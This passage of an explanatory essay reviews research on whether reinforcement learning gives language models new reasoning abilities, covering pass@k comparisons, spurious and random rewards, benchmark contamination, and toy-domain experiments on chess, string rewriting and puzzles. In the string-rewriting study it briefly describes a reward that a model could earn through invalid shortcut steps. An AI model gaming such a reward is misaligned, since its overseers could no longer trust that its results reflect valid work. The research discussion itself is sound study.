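Some of this text concerns character as well as skill. The pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by the Qwen3-235B thinking model. Any changes that post-training made to Qwen's moral reasoning can therefore affect another company's base model.

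A simple calculation shows how this can mislead. Suppose a habit has a probability of 0.1% in one model, and reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by 100, which brings it to 9%. The developer then trains the next model on the first one's transcripts, and we assume the habit starts there at the same 9%. Another hundredfold increase in the odds takes it to 91%. Someone who compared only the second model before and after reinforcement learning would conclude that reward had amplified a fairly common habit, when over two generations it had raised the habit's odds ten-thousandfold.

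In practice the transcripts are only part of the data, so the habit would probably start below 9%. The carryover should also be weaker in pretraining than in fine-tuning, where such text is more concentrated.

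## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model could not?

In most published tests, reinforcement learning makes a model far more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The trained model solves few problems that it had failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts before training, and it often fails some that it could solve before. The main tests cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, code and puzzles. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern comes from the way they measure it.

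### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It equals the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the problems, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem on each attempt.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%.

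| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, yet the base model overtakes it at the ninth.

To reduce noise, researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts $n$, count the successes $c$, and average over every way of choosing $k$ attempts from the $n$:

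$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If training applied the earlier formula for reward with a KL penalty to each problem separately, pass@k could not fall for any $k$. Wu and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *The Invisible Leash?* by showing that the formula would raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. A fall at large $k$ must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, most plausibly the weights that different problems share.

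### The result that opened the debate

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. The study also tested coding models and a model that reads images.

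The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results, one of them trained with the DAPO recipe, led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

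Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
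| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the held-out gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later, while pass@1 on the training problems kept rising. Some of the narrowing may be ordinary overfitting to a small training set. Less varied output explains only part of the narrowing, because the gap remained even when the trained model was sampled randomly enough to match the variety of the base model's output. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

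Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. They base this partly on the overlap between the problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

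They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in a solution, and each $q$ is the probability the model assigns to a token given the problem and the preceding tokens. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions.

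This check is weak evidence. It covers only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, and an average over tokens can hide one crucial step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution could therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never produce it.

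Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues infer that imitation can introduce reasoning patterns that training on reward does not. But R1 is a much larger model with its own pretraining, so the distilled model had access to far more knowledge than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

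Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while DAPO fell below it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 (55% to 67%).

### Lucky guesses

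An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high score at large $k$ may be weak evidence of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. This measure is called CoT-Pass@K, where "CoT" stands for "chain of thought". An 8-billion-parameter model read each solution several times to judge the reasoning, and the researchers checked doubtful cases by hand.

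They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ends. The two models differed little at large $k$ on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, unlike the DAPO training data.

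Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they removed AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had found valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Six problems are too few to settle much, and the model was smaller than the one Wen and colleagues tested. The automated judge might also mistake brevity for a gap in the argument, which would penalize the base model because its solutions on AIME 2024 average about 1,200 tokens and the trained model's about 6,900. Even so, lucky guesses probably explain a good part of the base model's late catch-up on AIME.

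Lucky guesses explain much less in coding, where a program has to pass every test. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models at 2,048 attempts and found the starting model slightly ahead on two versions, by 62.8% to 62.5% and 64.1% to 63.4%. Either the starting model catches up only after more than 1,024 attempts, or the two groups' test settings differ enough to change the result.

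### Longer training on more kinds of task

The developers of ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the long training run described earlier, argued that previous experiments had stopped too early. They also thought the pattern was specific to fields such as mathematics, where base models were already well trained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a theory in which both sides are right because a model first concentrates on approaches that already work, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, but explores other approaches during prolonged training, which can widen that range.

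Four ProRL researchers then joined Wu and colleagues to retest the model. Some of the tasks come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles.

| Task | One attempt: base / ProRL | Most attempts tested | At that number: base / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| Moving boxes to targets | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 35% / 49% |
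| Transforming a row of digits | 1% / 4% | 2,048 | 57% / 68% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |

On the first three tasks, ProRL leads at every number of attempts tested, which supports its developers' position. On graph coloring, though, the base model would probably catch up with more attempts, since it rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. The box task is a better candidate for a lasting gain, because the base model needed 16,384 attempts to match what ProRL achieved in about 512.

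The ProRL model's answers narrowed on leg-counting questions. It scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with two, and stayed at 30% through 1,024. It kept giving the same answers, including the wrong ones, so further attempts did not raise the score. The base model could have reached its perfect score on family relationships by guessing, because such questions have few possible answers and 1,024 attempts would cover them.

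Some apparent gains also come from formatting. The base model often gave usable answers in a form the grader rejected, whereas ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym tasks and generally answered in the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the grader more lenient before producing these figures. They suggest that the remaining gains may come from combining steps that the base model could already do, but not reliably together.

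### Counting gains and losses

An average score can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the earlier model, the trained model, both or neither ever solved them. They call the set of questions a model solves at least once its "empirical support". The "invisible leash" in their title refers to training's tendency to make a model more reliable on some questions in this set while it stops solving others.

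| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
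| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The attempts per question ranged from 256 for OLMo-2 to 8,192 for the smaller models on mathematics, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Some of this turnover is due to chance. If both models solved a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, the question would have about a 23% chance of being counted as lost and the same chance of being counted as gained. Chance therefore adds about equally to losses and gains, so it can't explain the gap between ProRL's 163 losses and 36 gains. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2, however, are small enough to be due to chance.

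The table partly supports the idea that gains are rarer where the base model was well trained. Of ProRL v2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, but so were 113 of its 175 losses. The table does not clearly support the idea that longer training eventually widens what a model can solve, since the second version of ProRL gained 12 more questions than the first but also lost 12 more. In a separate DAPO run of 300 steps, losses on one set of olympiad problems grew from 22 to 61 while gains shrank from 13 to 5. That run was short, so it tests only the early phase of the two-phase theory.

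A small amount of outside help can change the balance. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points. Their alternative repeats three steps:

1. sample each problem 256 times to find those the model solves very rarely or never;
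2. fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit;
3. run ordinary GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. Some of this gain may come from the choice of problems, but the design directly addresses groups in which every rollout fails, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Commercial pipelines are closer to this design than to the experiments of Yue and colleagues, because their mid-training and supervised fine-tuning also supply worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

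### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
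|---|---|
| a correct answer | 29.1 |
| the most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. Even for Qwen, rewards other than correctness changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

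Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. About 61% of the answers with code were correct, compared with roughly a third of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

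The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias from clipping, which tends to make common tokens more common. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and ε is 0.2, so the limits for one round are 0.68 and 1.02. If chance pushes the probability below 0.68, further penalties stop acting on the token but rewards still do, which tends to push it back up. The opposite correction would apply above 1.02, which no probability can reach. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections roughly cancel. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, and results varied by chance from run to run.

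*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen never did so on a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

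The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't show that memorization caused the gains. Long calculations differ from competition problems in many ways, and a habit of writing code that never runs may not help with them. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

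Later work has complicated the question. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the same stored rollouts and random rewards to two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The checkpoints responded differently, which must be due to their weights and not to which answers happened to earn reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping.

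Whichever explanation is right, a model can gain 20 points on a familiar benchmark from a reward that carries no information about the task. Such gains are therefore poor evidence of new ability, particularly in Qwen models, which many experiments on both sides of the pass@k debate used.

### What "never solved" can show

If a model fails a problem $n$ times in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

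$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failed attempts, the base model's true success rate could still be 0.3%, and after 8,192 it could be 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A test of 1,000 attempts would usually show no successes whether the rate was one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. But in a training run as long as R1-Zero's, a behavior that appears in one of every ten thousand rollouts would turn up about 530 times, even if it never became more common, while a one-in-a-trillion behavior would almost certainly never appear. The base model may therefore already have had a small but usable chance of solving a problem counted as "gained".

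Some problems that a base model can solve given thousands of attempts are still out of its reach in practice. ProRL raised the success rate on the harder graph-coloring task from 0% to 88%, a large change for anyone who wants an answer on the first try. An agent working on a real system often can't try again, and finding the one good attempt among 4,096 requires a reliable checker. The base model's pass@$k$ at large $k$ helps explain where an ability came from, but pass@1 is a closer measure of what the trained model will do.

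Pass@k also doesn't measure how a model solves a problem. A base model that solves a problem by trial and error gets the same score as a trained model that solves it with a proof. A new method could therefore become common in a model's solutions without the model solving any new problems.

Scale is another reason for caution. The 450-step run that Yue and colleagues followed produced about 460,000 rollouts, whereas Beam's produced more than 100 million. Most of the tests also involve writing one answer, without tools or feedback. Yue and colleagues say reinforcement learning might go beyond the base model through further scaling, better exploration and many-step interaction with an environment. Their results are good evidence about short runs on mathematics and code, but they don't set a limit for long agentic runs. Small models trained on fully known data allow a more direct test, because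 researchers can check whether an ability was in the pretraining text.

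## Small-scale experiments on abilities with known pretraining data

In experiments where researchers chose all of a model's pretraining data, reinforcement learning sometimes produced working procedures that appeared nowhere in that data. These procedures combined steps the model had already learned, and they usually emerged on problems just beyond what the model could reliably solve. On tasks that the data covered well, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable.

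When a commercial model shows a new behavior after reinforcement learning, that behavior may have been common, rare or absent in the pretraining text. Nobody can search trillions of tokens for a way of reasoning, and many developers don't publish the text.

### The chess study

Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters in the same stages as a commercial language model. In pretraining, the models learned to predict moves in human chess games played on Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position in their puzzle sets, so the models could not have memorized those positions.

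Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in chess moves. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model sampled several ways the game might continue. The researchers merged these continuations into a tree, wrote the tree out as a sequence of moves, and added the best continuation as the answer. Finally, they ran GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each and a pass-or-fail reward.

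Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the final success rate very well. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest reinforcement-learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. A curve based on loss explained 70% of the variation in success before reinforcement learning and 98% after a lot of it. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't erase the differences between the starting models. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

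For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the compute budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A formula fitted to all the runs gives about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These are shares of arithmetic operations, not chip time. Frontier developers have also moved toward a larger share for reinforcement learning, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages there.

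Those shares are for success on a single attempt. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in sixteen attempts, stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, whereas more pretraining raised it. The team's model page, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, gives scores for the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning. The 680-million-parameter model solved 18% of puzzles in one attempt and 55% in sixteen after 0.64 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with 43% and 81% after 48 billion.

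To test whether the earlier results hold for text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical data. They then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints, taken from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens into pretraining. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached better final scores, and those with longer pretraining improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size and one pretraining run, it is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact numbers.

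### What reward did to individual moves

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences, each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to some power α:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

After 750 steps of reinforcement learning on a 50-million-parameter model, sharpening, which makes a model's predictions uniformly more confident, explained about half of the change at the median position. It explained less than 8% of the change at a quarter of positions and more than 93% at another quarter, so reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the model.

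On easy puzzles, the most common change was that a correct move already among the model's top three became more likely. Two other changes were more frequent on hard puzzles. In one, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In the other, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's most likely wrong move gained probability.

One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move became the most likely, although another wrong move kept substantial probability.

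A move just below the 5% threshold would still appear in about a third of groups of eight attempts, so training could easily find some of the moves counted as "nearly absent". The evidence against uniform sharpening is therefore stronger than the evidence that training found moves the model would practically never have played.

The models' reasoning also improved unevenly. They considered more and better alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ordinary language models playing chess, with a graded reward for the quality of each move. Even with this detailed feedback, all of the models leveled off far below expert play, and the paper's evidence suggests that the cause was a poor understanding of chess from pretraining.

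### One format crowds out the others

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of public mathematics data. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognizably different styles. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in plain language. The researchers then ran PPO with rewards for correct answers to school word problems and counted how often the models used each style.

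A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's style during its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a KL penalty ten times as large, the model still gave some plain-language answers, its final pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 held steady.

It is hard to predict which style will win:

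- One small model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's.
- Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining hardly changed the starting proportions but reversed the outcome. OpenMathInstruct1's style won even though it was less accurate at the start, and the final model was worse.
- A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets moved to plain language, which had been its rarest style. TinyGSM's style had been more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to learn to solve problems in words.

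According to the formula for reward with a KL penalty, two styles that both solve a problem should both remain, so the formula doesn't predict such a collapse. One likely reason for the collapse is that the first few tokens largely determine the style, and the network uses the same weights to produce them for every problem. A style that succeeds more often overall can then become more likely with every update, even on problems where the other style would have worked.

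The reward for correctness selected a whole set of habits that a model had learned together, though this set is a style of answer and not a character. The selection extended to details that shouldn't affect the answer. During reinforcement learning, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more consistent about which quotation marks it put around comments in its code.

The training also improved the models' mathematical ability. After reinforcement learning on school word problems, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets raised its score on the harder MATH-500 from 33.4% to 43.8%, while a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone improved only from 4.8% to 9.6%. Both OpenMathInstruct datasets contain problems resembling those in MATH-500, so the model with the more relevant pretraining again gained more.

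### Combining skills the model already has

A model may know every part of a task without ever having combined them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ repeats its last letter, then $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "cbaa". The model first learned the individual functions by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for working out combinations.

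The model learned to apply function combinations it had not seen in training, including ones with more functions than it had practiced combining. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these results. According to Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at each function but unable to combine them.

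Several later experiments also found that training tasks need to require models to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both.

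Programming is a partial exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem involved one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. The researchers think this worked because joining two pieces of simulation code often doesn't require a new idea. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

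Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems. When supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When fine-tuning had included no chains, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each part separately.

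The starting model may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with a large pretrained model, which may already have had some ability to combine steps because ordinary text is full of multi-step procedures. Reward would then have strengthened that ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, and their own experiment avoids the problem by training a model from scratch.

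Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to more numbers and to new structures of calculation. They mastered calculations that divide evenly into two parts before long, lopsided chains, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided structures.

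### Shortcuts that were not in the data

Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". Applying the two rules in order turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps, so it did not include a direct jump from "bae" to "a".

The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit. The reward checked the format and the final symbol but not whether each step followed the rules, so the model could also earn it by making an invalid jump.

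Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. The training mixture included neither group and consisted mostly of problems the model could already solve one rule at a time. The model first became better at single-rule steps. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 updates and overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500. By then the model was increasingly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

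For comparison, the researchers also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but soon leveled off, and the model made many more invalid jumps. Their explanation is that GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's push toward that step is proportional to

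$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid jump appears in one success and six failures. The jump's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it less likely. Imitation trains only on the successful attempts, so it copies the jump. But GRPO would also reinforce an invalid jump if it were more common in successes than in failures. It favors valid steps here only because invalid ones usually lead to the wrong answer.

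Pretraining still mattered a lot. The shortcuts spread when the pretraining data often contained several simplifying steps in a row. In a control run, simplifying steps were about as common but less often consecutive, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts. Training with reward produced the shortcuts, but this depended on the model having already learned to carry out short sequences of steps.

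The result also held for an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, simplifying logic circuits. Fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, using a notation of made-up symbols. Before GRPO, it rarely solved the harder circuits, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of four increasingly difficult groups, with only 16 attempts per circuit. It also correctly used a shortcut on 7 of 9 suitable circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

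This is the clearest evidence in these studies that reinforcement learning can add a procedure instead of making the model use an existing one more often. But the problems are hard because of the space limit. The starting model knew all the rules and ran out of room to apply them, so the experiments show that reward can train a model to compress steps it already knows, not that it can teach new rules.

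### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

Sun and colleagues also studied problems on which the starting model failed completely. They invented a programming language for writing solutions to Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They did not control the pretraining data of their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but that data could not have included programs in a language that didn't yet exist.

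In one family of puzzles, the model must design a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colors. The model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The researchers call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

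The model probably wrote a few working programs even during the plateau. Each step sampled 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, a working program would appear about once every 13 steps, often enough for the reward to start making such programs more common. Partial credit thus seems to have brought the model to a point where it could produce complete solutions, though rarely.

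This did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and leveled off while complete successes stayed at zero. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the target puzzles. Training on other pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the color sequences, whereas training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

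Although the programming language was new, building these factories resembles designing finite-state machines, a standard computer science topic that the model had very likely read about. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance, but it provides less evidence about whether the underlying strategy was new to the model.

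### How far a task can be from the training data

Difficulty relative to the training data explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied this difficulty directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on different ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

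Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range by up to 42%. These gains disappeared when the training problems were much harder than anything in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues found no gain at large $k$ because standard mathematics and coding tests fall within what pretraining covers.

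The other experiments mostly fit this picture.

| Task relative to the starting model | Usual effect of reinforcement learning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | more reliable, with pass@k flat or lower at large k | arithmetic with 2–10 operations; word problems in *Echo Chamber* |
| Occasional success, or a path through easier tasks or partial credit | solves problems it previously failed | arithmetic with 11–14 operations; string-rewriting shortcuts; color-sequence puzzles |
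| No success and no such path | little or no improvement | the hardest Manufactoria puzzles; chains of algebra problems without earlier examples |

The chess result is harder to explain, because pass@16 barely changed even though the models still had many hard puzzles left to solve. One possible reason is that 70% of the puzzles used for reinforcement learning came from the two easiest of five groups. The larger models could already solve many of these, so most of the training was probably in the range where reward improves reliability.

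How well reinforcement learning extends a model's skills depends on the model's familiarity with the subject as well as the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers at a school. When the pretraining data contained no simple problems in a second setting, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. But if these percentages are shares of tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens and 0.1% is 10 million. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so the 1% threshold can't simply be applied to a web-scale corpus.

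Mid-training can bring a task within the range where reinforcement learning works. For the same total compute, mid-training on problems near the model's limit followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

### Limits of toy domains

These experiments are precise because they leave out much of what makes language models useful. They use tasks such as chess puzzles, which have one correct answer, and string rewriting, where a program can check every rewrite. Ordinary text mixes facts, style and reasoning, and many tasks have no exact check.

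Results may also change with model size. In *Echo Chamber*, going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters changed which style became dominant, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger still. Their pretraining text contains at least some examples of most human skills, so a component that is absent from a toy model's data may only be rare in theirs. They are also trained with reinforcement learning for far longer. The broader data and longer training should widen the range of tasks on which reward can produce new abilities, but none of these studies measures by how much.

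These studies provide even less evidence about dispositions, because a model pretrained only on chess moves or rewritten strings has no personas for reward to select among. The closest result is in *Echo Chamber*, where a model had learned competing answer styles and rewarding only correctness changed the style it used for almost every question.

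## Persona features as the channel through which fine-tuning changes behavior

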